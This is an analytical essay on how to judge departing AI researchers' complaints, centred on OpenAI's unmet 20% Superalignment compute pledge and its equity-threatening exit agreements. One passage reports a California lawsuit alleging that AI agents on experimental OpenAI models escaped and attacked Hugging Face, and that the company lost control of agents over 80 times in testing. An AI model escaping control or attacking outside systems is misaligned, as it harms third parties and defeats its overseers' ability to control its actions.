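# Strategic disagreement and misconduct in departing AI researchers' accounts

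## Four kinds of claim in departing researchers' accounts

A departing account is what a researcher says about an AI company, publicly or under oath, on leaving it or afterwards, whether the researcher resigned or the company fired them. Most such accounts mix complaints of different sorts. Suppose that one resignation letter contains these two sentences:

> We should have waited a year before training a larger model.
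>
> In March we released a model before finishing the tests that our own policy requires.

The first sentence is an argument about timing. A reader can weigh it by asking what the company's leaders knew, what they expected their rivals to do and whether waiting a year would have improved safety. The leaders can answer with reasons of their own, and the question may stay open for years even if both sides are honest. The second sentence can be checked by comparing the policy, the test log and the release date, all of which someone at the company has. An essay by the chief executive on the benefits of moving fast would be a fair reply to the first sentence but would not address the second. Confirming one sentence also doesn't make the other more credible, because the company could have completed the tests and still had a foolish strategy, or had a sound strategy and left the tests unfinished.

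A departure alone shows very little, because people leave for many reasons. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic have had well-known resignations tied to safety concerns. But Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counts at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within about a week in February 2026, and their stated reasons ranged from general unease about the world to an objection to advertisements in ChatGPT. The two who left xAI posted friendly farewells.

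### Frontier labs and their safety staff

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* defines these models as large systems that learn from vast datasets and that people reuse across many applications. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, a company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" one, with heavier duties, if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million (Mayer Brown, 2025).

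Some researchers at these companies build what Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, called safety guardrails. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They also build the filters and monitoring that limit misuse, and report to whoever decides on a release. Much of this work follows the lab's safety framework, its published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding when to hold them back. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025).

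An outsider can read the framework and the test results that the lab chooses to publish, but usually can't see how long the tests really ran, how many chips a safety team received or who objected at the release meeting. SB 53 also lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets or security.

Even a state government can struggle to find out what happened inside an AI company. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is one side's account, but if it is even roughly right, a member of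 the public with no subpoena has little hope of learning such facts except from people who worked there.

Insiders also miss things. According to the same complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the agents' escape only days later, when Hugging Face reported the attack. A researcher may know their own team's test schedule exactly but have heard only gossip about another team's.

### What each kind of claim must show

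*Strategic disagreement* is the claim that the lab chose a bad course under uncertainty, without any claim that it broke a promise, deceived anyone or breached a safety standard. A dispute stays in this category if the choice was uncertain, made openly, and made by people entitled to make it. A choice is uncertain if informed people could reasonably have disagreed about it at the time, whatever happened later. It is open if the people with a right to know about it could find out, even if the lab didn't announce it publicly. Entitlement depends on the lab's own rules, which normally allow a chief executive to decide to train a larger model but probably don't allow a product manager to overrule a safety committee.

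A *broken promise* takes more proof than the phrase suggests. The critic has to produce:

- the words, definite enough that someone could fail to keep them;
- the recipient, since a pledge to a named team differs from a hope voiced to the press;
- the deadline, without which the lab can always answer "not yet";
- the shortfall, measured in the same units as the promise;
- the absence of an agreed release, because a team that accepted 200 chips in place of 500 has no broken promise to complain of.

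Nearly every item on that list matters for OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and study AI models) to safety research. Breaking the pledge would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had lied, since it may have made the pledge sincerely and then run short of chips.

*Deception* is the claim that the lab or its leaders said something they knew to be false, or left out facts that made what they said misleading. Establishing it requires showing that someone made a statement to an audience, that the statement was false or misleading, and that the speaker knew this. The speaker's knowledge is usually the hardest part to establish. A spokesperson who repeats a false figure in good faith has not deceived anyone, although the colleague who supplied the figure may have. The audience matters because a company addresses several. If executives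 tell the board that testing is unfinished but tell customers that it is complete, only the customers can claim they were deceived.

*Corner-cutting* is the claim that the lab skipped or weakened a safety step that its own rules or accepted practice required. The critic must identify the standard and show that the lab departed from it and that the people responsible knew this. Standards can differ between labs, which makes these claims hard to compare. SB 53 sets no particular level of safety, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, and developers have to state their own. A release after two weeks of testing might therefore breach one lab's demanding framework but comply with another's vague one. An outsider who counted only breaches would end up preferring the lab that had promised less, which is a reason to compare the labs' standards as well as their compliance.

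### Checkable specifics and culture judgements

Each of the four kinds of claim can be made as a checkable specific or as a culture judgement, which gives eight possibilities. A checkable specific is definite enough that a document, a record or a witness could show it to be false. A culture judgement is an overall assessment of a lab's habits, priorities or values that no single record could refute. The examples in the table are invented.

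| Kind of claim | Checkable specific | Culture judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic disagreement | "Two-thirds of last year's research budget went to larger models, and half would have been wiser." | "The lab is too impatient." |
| Broken promise | "The lab promised my team 500 chips by June and delivered 80." | "Promises to safety staff never meant much there." |
| Deception | "The chief executive told the board that testing was complete, an hour after reading that it wasn't." | "You can't take the leaders at their word." |
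| Corner-cutting | "The March model went out without the outside review that our rules require." | "Safety always loses to the launch date." |

The top row, strategic disagreement, differs slightly from the rest because only the factual premise can be checked. Financial records would show whether two-thirds of the budget went to larger models, but not whether spending half on them would have been wiser.

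A judgement about a lab's culture can be informative. Someone who worked there for three years may have made hundreds of small observations that would each look trivial in print, and "safety always loses to the launch date" might accurately summarize them, or it might summarize only one bad quarter. The reader can't tell which, and the lab can't clear itself, because the critic could dismiss even ten delayed launches as exceptions. Asking for the incidents behind the judgement is useful because it shows whether the judgement rests on anything specific. How far the judgement or a specific claim should move a reader depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the accusation is true than if it is false.

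Real documents usually mix the two forms. In the opening pages of the California complaint, the attorney general blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (a culture judgement). Nearby, he makes much more specific allegations that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies (corner-cutting), that it misled the public about how securely it tested its models (deception), and that it admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The last is the easiest to check, because the admission either exists or doesn't. Taken alone, though, it fits none of the four kinds, because losing control of an agent is an accident until someone shows what the staff had undertaken to do about it or what they told people afterwards.

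### How a strategic bet becomes misconduct

A lab might release a model two months early because its leaders expect a less careful rival to release a similar one. Many safety researchers would call that a mistake. But if the board approved the release after hearing a fair account of the risks, and the lab told customers how much testing it had done, the release is a bet, and a researcher who resigns over it has a strategic disagreement with the lab.

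The same decision becomes misconduct if it involves deception, a broken promise or corner-cutting, and one release can involve all three. The lab deceives people if it conceals the decision, for example by letting customers believe that testing ran its full length. It breaks a promise if, for example, it had told an outside testing group that it would wait for the group's report. Its leaders cut corners if they evade a required review, perhaps by labeling the new model a minor update because minor updates skip the safety committee.

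Whether a decision counts as misconduct doesn't depend on how it turns out. If a lab lied about its testing, an early release was misconduct even if it harmed nobody. A risky decision made openly and with proper approval is only a bad bet, even if it ends in disaster. Misconduct in this sense includes more than illegal acts, and whether whistleblower law protects the person who reports it is a separate question.

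Every company keeps secrets, so not all secrecy should count as concealment. A lab that declines to publish its training methods has hidden something without misleading anyone. SB 53 suggests a workable test. A developer that redacts a safety document must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, so readers at least know that something is missing. The law also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A lab that ignores a rule still on its website is cutting a corner, whereas one that openly drops the rule may be making a poor choice, or breaking a promise if it had undertaken to keep the rule.

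### Three legal analogies

American courts have long had to separate bad decisions from wrongdoing, mostly in disputes between companies and their shareholders. Three of their doctrines help readers interpret departing researchers' accounts, but only as analogies, and they do not establish whether any lab broke the law.

The business judgment rule covers strategic bets. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out to be unwise, if the directors made it with due care and in good faith and most of them had no conflicting interest in it. According to the summary of the leading case in Open Casebook's *Aronson v. Lewis*, the rule no longer protects directors when there is evidence that they were uninformed, acted in bad faith or put their own interests first. It also doesn't cover directors who never really made a decision.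 In an opinion available from the Delaware Courts, the judge in a lawsuit over the hiring and dismissal of a Disney executive expressed reluctance to question a disinterested board but let the case proceed, because the plaintiffs alleged that the directors had exercised no business judgment at all. An outsider reading a researcher's objection to a lab's strategy can likewise ask how the leaders made the decision before asking whether it was a good one.

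The deference itself is harder to extend to risks that fall on outsiders. Delaware justifies its lenient standard of care on the ground that rational stockholders would want directors to take risks in good faith. Stockholders chose the investment and share in the gains. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) stresses that the money at risk is theirs, even though the directors run the business. Someone whose hospital loses its computers to a runaway AI agent made no such choice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means that it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company that California is suing, has the same legal form. That form gives directors more interests to weigh, but it doesn't mean that the people exposed to the risk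 have consented to it. An outsider can therefore accept that a lab's leaders were entitled to take a risk and still object to bearing it.

Caremark duties, named after a 1996 Delaware decision, concern how directors handle warnings. BCLP's *Recent Delaware Cases Clarify Caremark Oversight Duties for Directors and Executive Officers* distinguishes directors who set up no system for hearing about serious risks from those who had a system but consciously ignored red flags. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) describes the best-known recent case, in which a listeria outbreak from Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people and forced a total recall. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors to proceed. In a later decision involving McDonald's, published by Justia, a Delaware court extended the duty to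 corporate officers.

A Caremark claim is hard to prove because the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, according to the blog post *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019). A board that creates a reasonable monitoring system and watches it in good faith is safe from such a claim, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (2022). Readers of a departing researcher's account can likewise ask who received the researcher's warning and what they did next. Executives who read the warning, sought a second opinion and went ahead did not ignore it.

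The analogy to Blue Bell fails in two ways. First, although three customers died, a stockholder brought the suit over harm to the company, and a Caremark claim gives nothing to people harmed by a product. Second, a frontier lab pays people to look for danger, so it will have more warnings on file than an ice cream factory. An outsider can therefore infer less from the mere existence of an unheeded memo at a lab than from one at Blue Bell.

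In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when a company can be liable for stating an opinion that proves wrong. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, said in the registration statement for a stock offering that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the stock sued. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it. "We believe our conduct is lawful" misleads if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. It doesn't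 mislead just because one junior attorney had doubts while six senior colleagues approved. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare was liable.

Almost all of this reasoning still applies if "lawful" is replaced with "safe to release". A lab that says it believes a model is safe misleads people if it ran no serious tests, or if its testers advised against release and it did not disclose this. One dissenting researcher does not make the statement misleading, and a departing researcher who writes an account may well be in the junior attorney's position. But counting heads is a crude guide, because if the lone dissenter was the only person who ran the relevant test, the six approvals are much weaker evidence.

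Kagan also observes in her opinion that a chief executive who says "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" implies a closer look at the stock than one who believes there is enough to meet demand. The same reasoning applies to critics of a company, so a researcher who writes that a review lasted four days when the rules required thirty implies some knowledge of the review's dates.

*Omnicare* is a poor match for accusations of deception against a lab because it differs in intent and audience. The case concerned section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable for misleading statements whether or not they meant to deceive, whereas an accusation of deception requires knowledge. Section 11 also protects only people who bought the securities, and covers only what was in the registration statement.

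Anthropic now has such buyers, having raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). In its filing the month before, it warned investors that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz thought the filing still played down the danger a good deal (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Under *Omnicare*, that criticism could not support a claim unless somebody identified the particular facts that Anthropic left out, and even then only an investor could sue.

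Most people whom an AI accident might hurt will never buy the developer's stock, and if they read anything, it is blog posts and safety reports. SB 53 comes closer to protecting them than securities law does. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and bars large ones from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, so a lab that sincerely believed a false statement without reasonable grounds could still be in breach.

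## Jan Leike and OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment and publicly promised it a large amount of computing power. Ten months later Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned and complained that his researchers had struggled to get enough of it. Although the promise included a percentage, a baseline and a term of years, OpenAI's wording makes it hard to check whether the company kept it.

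### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), an announcement about superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and it admitted that nobody there knew how to control them. Its new team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, or getting it to follow human intent, in four years. The team planned to do this mainly by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person.

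OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence over the following four years. "Secured to date" seems to fix the baseline in July 2023, so chips that OpenAI bought in 2025 would not increase the amount promised. But a company can secure chips by contract long before they arrive, and OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured. Some readers at the time thought the company had promised a fifth of all the compute it expected to have over the next four years. The four-year term gives a final date of July 2027 but no interim dates.

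OpenAI's pledge is also less clear about who would receive the compute than most later accounts suggest. At the top of the page, OpenAI introduces the team and the 20% in one sentence, as parts of a single effort. Further down, it assigns the compute to the alignment problem, calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and adds that it expects "many teams to contribute". Under that wording, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving part of the compute to researchers outside Superalignment.

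Leike and Sutskever are the announcement's two named authors. Leike also promoted the pledge on Twitter, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He was therefore well placed to know what OpenAI meant, but he shares some responsibility for the pledge's vagueness.

### Leike's resignation thread

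Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on May 17, 2024. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024). This is a strategic disagreement, because a company's leaders are entitled to set its priorities, and informed people differed in 2024 over how soon superintelligence might arrive and how much effort to devote to it then.

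His complaint about compute was more concrete. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", he wrote in a post that Kahn (2024) quotes in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, adding that the research was getting harder to do. This claim could be checked against the team's requests and OpenAI's allocation records. It is a modest claim, since "sometimes" leaves room for months when the team had enough. A team can also run short while receiving everything its employer promised, if its experiments grow faster than its allocation. Leike didn't mention the 20% in that post, and his complaint about scarce compute doesn't by itself accuse OpenAI of breaking its pledge.

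Leike's best-remembered line is that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The part about culture is a judgement, while the part about processes comes closer to a claim of corner-cutting. But Leike named no process, product or rule, so a reader would not know which document to ask for to check it. The judgement still has some value because it came from OpenAI's head of alignment.

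Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied in a joint post. They thanked Leike, agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work, and called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and strong security. According to Kahn, their approach emphasized testing models then in development much more than theoretical ways of making future, more powerful models safe.

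That is a fair reply to the disagreement over priorities, because it gives readers a strategy to compare with Leike's. But it doesn't address whether the team had the chips it needed. Kahn quotes nothing from the post about the team's compute, and OpenAI did not respond when he asked for comment on the pledge.

### What Fortune's sources reported

Kahn's article appeared in Fortune four days after Leike's posts. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never given it the promised compute. They said the team received far less, through a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute, but leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that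 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn.

All of these people said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. That could have been true even if OpenAI was keeping its promise, since equal deliveries over four years would have given the team only about 4% by May 2024. The refused requests are more informative because they show that the team wanted more compute than it was getting. OpenAI could therefore hardly explain a low allocation by saying that the researchers had no use for the chips.

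In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor, and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If the November crisis caused most of the problem, OpenAI may have been sincere when it made the pledge in July and later failed to keep it. A shortage from the first weeks would make it more likely that OpenAI had never planned to find the chips, although a general scarcity could also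 explain it.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements then put at risk if a former employee criticized the company. Because they are anonymous, readers can't tell how many of them had seen a budget and how many had heard about it from a colleague. The team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it, and six people from so small a group may be repeating what one person told them.

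Still, it would be surprising for six people to agree on a false account that OpenAI could disprove with one page of its records. Their testimony is good evidence that the team received little compute, but weaker evidence of a broken promise, because they would have told Kahn much the same thing if OpenAI had been planning to deliver most of the compute in the final year. One source acknowledged this difficulty, saying that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it could mean 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

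### What ten months of delivery could prove

Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and owed 20 of them by July 2027. An even schedule would deliver 5 units a year, while a back-loaded one might deliver 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth. Leike resigned about ten months into the first year, when OpenAI would have owed ten-twelfths of that year's installment, or about 4.2 units on the even schedule and 0.8 units on the back-loaded one.

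| Schedule | Units in years 1 to 4 | Units due after ten months | If the team had received 1 unit | If the team had received 0.5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 behind | 3.7 behind |
| Back-loaded | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 0.8 | 0.2 ahead | 0.3 behind |

A team that had received 1 unit would have less than a quarter of what it was due under the even schedule, but slightly more than it was due under the back-loaded one. The team's compute would therefore be seriously delayed under the first schedule and on time under the second, and OpenAI did not publish a schedule with the pledge.

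Even if OpenAI had fallen behind an even schedule by May 2024, it could still have kept the promise. It would have had 38 months left to deliver the other 19 units, or half a unit a month. That is five times the rate at which the team had received compute until then, but only a fifth more than the even schedule's 0.42 units a month.

On the reading most favorable to the team, OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's chips for the whole period. If all its chips could do 100 units of computation a year, OpenAI would have owed the team almost 17 units by May 2024 and 80 by the end. If the team had received 1 unit by May 2024, it would have had about 6% of what was due by then.

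Back-loading the compute had a good-faith rationale. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute once it worked, so the need for chips would naturally come late. Waiting would also have made the promise easier to keep, because the baseline was fixed while the company was growing. If OpenAI had 800 units of compute to use in the fourth year, the final 17 would take only about 2% of them.

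But according to Kahn's source, nobody told the team about any schedule. If OpenAI had chosen a back-loaded one in 2023, a planning document from that year should show it. Without such a document, the company could excuse any shortfall until July 2027 by saying the rest was coming, and researchers would have had almost nothing to rely on when planning experiments.

### What disbanding the team changed

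After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. If OpenAI had promised the compute to the team, the disbanding settles the question. A team that had received 1 unit by then would end with 1 unit out of 20 under either schedule, because OpenAI could not deliver 17 units in 2027 to a team it had closed in 2024.

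If OpenAI promised the compute to the alignment problem, whether it kept its pledge depends on what the researchers did next and how many chips they had. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company had moved them into its broader research arm. Some safety experts thought that a separate team had been a mistake. They had a point, because alignment researchers who work beside the people training new models may influence those models more than a separate group could. But Holmes also thought that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Moving the researchers also doesn't guarantee that any compute moved with them.

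Not all safety work would count toward the pledge, either. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI described the Superalignment team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. In their post, Altman and Brockman emphasized testing models already in development. That testing may have been a good use of chips, but OpenAI could not fairly count all of them toward a promise about superintelligence.

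The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still keep the promise on this second reading. It could show its progress by publishing how much compute all its teams have used for superintelligence alignment since July 2023, and how much it had secured by then.

### Evidence from 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the passages on the pledge from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters that its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One of the team's researchers said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. In the quoted passage, its denial comes after the claim about hardware,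 not after the 1% to 2% figure.

Even with this figure, whether the team was behind depends on the schedule and on how much compute OpenAI used each year. If OpenAI used 100 units a year, 1% to 2% over ten months is about 0.8 to 1.7 units, which is at most 40% of what the even schedule required but enough for the back-loaded one. If the 100 units had to last all four years, OpenAI used only 25 a year, and the team received about 0.2 to 0.4 units, too little for either schedule.

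Farrow and Marantz report a conversation that is more damaging to OpenAI, in which Leike complained to Murati about the compute and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had expected a large delivery in the fourth year, she would presumably have mentioned it. If the account is accurate, the back-loaded schedule looks much less like OpenAI's plan and more like an excuse that an outsider could construct afterwards.

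Murati's remark still doesn't prove deception. She may have meant that OpenAI's leaders knew in July 2023 that they couldn't spare the chips, in which case they misled the public. Or she may have meant that the 20% figure looked hopeless in hindsight, which is compatible with an honest but careless promise. Mowshowitz titles his discussion "Superalignment Was Always Fake", which goes further than the remark supports. Messages or compute forecasts from the weeks before the announcement would be much better evidence of what the leaders believed.

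Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Farrow and Marantz also drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Those memos concern a wider set of alleged deceptions by Altman, and Amodei had left OpenAI in 2020, well before the pledge. The estimate of 1% to 2% rests on what the four people told the reporters. Some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn in 2024, so the two groups may not add up to ten independent witnesses.

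A month later, former employees testified in *Musk v. Altman*, where Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at the company "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). He had founded a competing lab by then, though parts of his testimony helped OpenAI's defense. His view of the team's importance helps explain why its members felt let down, but it isn't evidence of how much compute they received.

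Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a separate OpenAI team that studied the risks of highly capable AI, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024, members could look for other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her concentrate on the work she wanted to do. Her account is some evidence against the idea that safety work simply carried on elsewhere, although she was not describing the Superalignment researchers' new posts. The Mendocino Voice also places the end of Superalignment in late 2024, but Kahn reported it as it happened in May 2024, so his date is more reliable.

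Neither witness gave a figure for the team's compute in the testimony these outlets reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). An outsider can learn little about the pledge from the verdict, because Musk's case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, not one team's share of the compute.

The wording of the promise comes from OpenAI's announcement, and Leike has said under his own name that his team sometimes ran short of compute. OpenAI also acknowledged moving the team's researchers into other groups. But the claims about the size of the allocation, the refused requests and the lack of an agreed measure all come from people whom the reporters did not name. Their accounts are consistent, and they make it likely that the team received a small share and that OpenAI's leaders were not working toward 20%. That conclusion is less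 certain than one based on the company's allocation records would be.

### Whether this was ordinary management

OpenAI's best defense is that companies routinely move resources between teams. No one could have known in July 2023 how many chips each project would need the following spring, and quarterly budgets let leaders adjust. Commercial products also bring in money and partners, which pay for more compute, some of which can go to safety research. One of OpenAI's lawyers touched on this when he asked Campbell about the massive computing power that AI development requires and that Microsoft supplied through its deals with the company. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

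If OpenAI had never publicly pledged a specific share of its compute, this defense would probably succeed. The research might not have worked, and a leader could reasonably decide that the chips would do more good elsewhere. An outsider could apply the spirit of the business judgment rule to OpenAI's executives and treat Leike's complaint about compute as part of his disagreement over priorities.

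OpenAI published the 20% figure on a page it also used to recruit. It told successful machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch" and invited them to apply. Someone deciding whether to change fields or turn down another job had good reason to treat the compute as part of the offer, because alignment researchers can't run large experiments without chips. The New Yorker estimated that the promised share could be worth more than a billion dollars.

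The pledge also affected existing OpenAI staff. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that it "was a pretty effective retention tool". The remark doesn't show that Altman made the pledge to retain staff. But if researchers stayed or joined because of it, they gave OpenAI something in return, which does not happen with an ordinary line in a quarterly budget.

Changing circumstances could justify revising the promise, and OpenAI could have done so honestly. In early 2024, it could have announced that it was no longer able to provide 20%, given a new figure and its reasons, and let employees and applicants decide what to do. Critics might still have called that a broken promise, a dispute that also arises over Anthropic's revised safety policy, but nobody would have had to rely on a number the company had abandoned. Instead, OpenAI's announcement remains on its website with the original pledge and no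 note of any change. If the anonymous accounts are right and other teams did not take up the missing compute, OpenAI broke its promise, even if each decision to move the chips was sensible.

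## OpenAI's exit agreements and research said to have been held back

The people who told Fortune about the Superalignment team's compute stayed anonymous partly because OpenAI's exit agreements put their equity at risk. Those agreements caused a scandal in May 2024, and within a week leaked documents established what they contained. A later complaint, that OpenAI held back economic research that made AI look bad, is much harder to judge because outsiders haven't seen the research.

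### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Vested units were earned pay, which people normally keep when they leave a company. But the units did not trade on a stock exchange, so holders could sell them only in tender offers, which are sales that OpenAI occasionally organized.

Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, published the clause under which OpenAI would cancel these units if employees left and did not sign a "general release" within 60 days. Employees accepted the clause when they joined. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, so even an employee who read the clause closely could have expected to promise only that.

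The release that OpenAI gave departing staff also contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. Such a clause can forbid criticism that is true and based entirely on public information, so it restricts more than a confidentiality agreement, which protects a company's secrets, or defamation law, which deals with false statements. On Piper's reading, a former employee could have broken OpenAI's clause by telling a friend that one of the company's published papers was poor.

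The promise lasted for life, and a secrecy clause made it a breach even to admit that the agreement existed, Piper wrote in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which she thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI threatened to take back departing employees' vested equity unless they promised not to criticize the company, and it offered them nothing new in return. In an ordinary severance deal, a company might offer extra money for such a promise, and an employee who refused would keep her vested equity. Vox reported that some former employees had seven days to decide, although OpenAI extended the deadline when they objected. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", as Business Insider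 reported.

The secrecy clause protected the rest of the arrangement. Job applicants could not ask about terms they had never heard of, and outsiders who noticed that former OpenAI staff rarely criticized the company could not know that many of them had promised not to.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024), refused to sign the exit agreement. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and in its ability to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He risked all of his vested equity by refusing, with no assurance at the time that OpenAI would let him keep any. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before him who hadn't signed.

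Kokotajlo could tell people that the agreement existed because he had not agreed to the secrecy clause. His willingness to lose so much money is good evidence that he was sincere, since few people would give up that much for the right to repeat something they didn't believe. It is weaker evidence that he was right about OpenAI, because sincere people make mistakes. Vox soon obtained the documents, so people didn't have to rely on his word about the exit terms for long. But the documents did not confirm his other criticisms, such as his later claim about a test of Microsoft's Bing.

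### Who knew about the threat to equity

Altman responded on May 18, 2024, the day after Piper's first article, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity, which he said should never have been there. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he added.

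OpenAI may well never have canceled anyone's units, but this doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because the company would never have to cancel any if every departing employee signed to avoid losing millions.

On May 22, Vox published more documents, which cast doubt on Altman's claim of ignorance. Altman and other senior executives had signed them, as Gizmodo reported, but different executives had signed different documents.

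| Who signed | What they signed | What the signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Incorporation papers of April 10, 2023, which gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity | Whether he had read those clauses, and whether he knew how the company was using the exit papers |
| Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | A separation letter that required staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units | Whether they knew that the release also banned criticism |
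| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | The exit agreement containing the ban | Whether he had read what he signed |

Of these, Altman's signature is the weakest evidence that he knew about the threat. A chief executive signs incorporation papers whether or not he has studied every clause about equity, so the signature is almost as likely if he didn't know as if he did. It does rule out the excuse that such papers never reached him.

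Kwon's position is more awkward because he signed a letter stating plainly that people had to sign the release to keep their units. In a message to employees that leaked to Vox, he acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019, according to Lakhani. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote, and he took the blame for the delay. Vox also had exit papers with the same kind of terms dated April 29, 2024, so OpenAI was still sending them out around the time Kwon said his colleagues noticed the problem.

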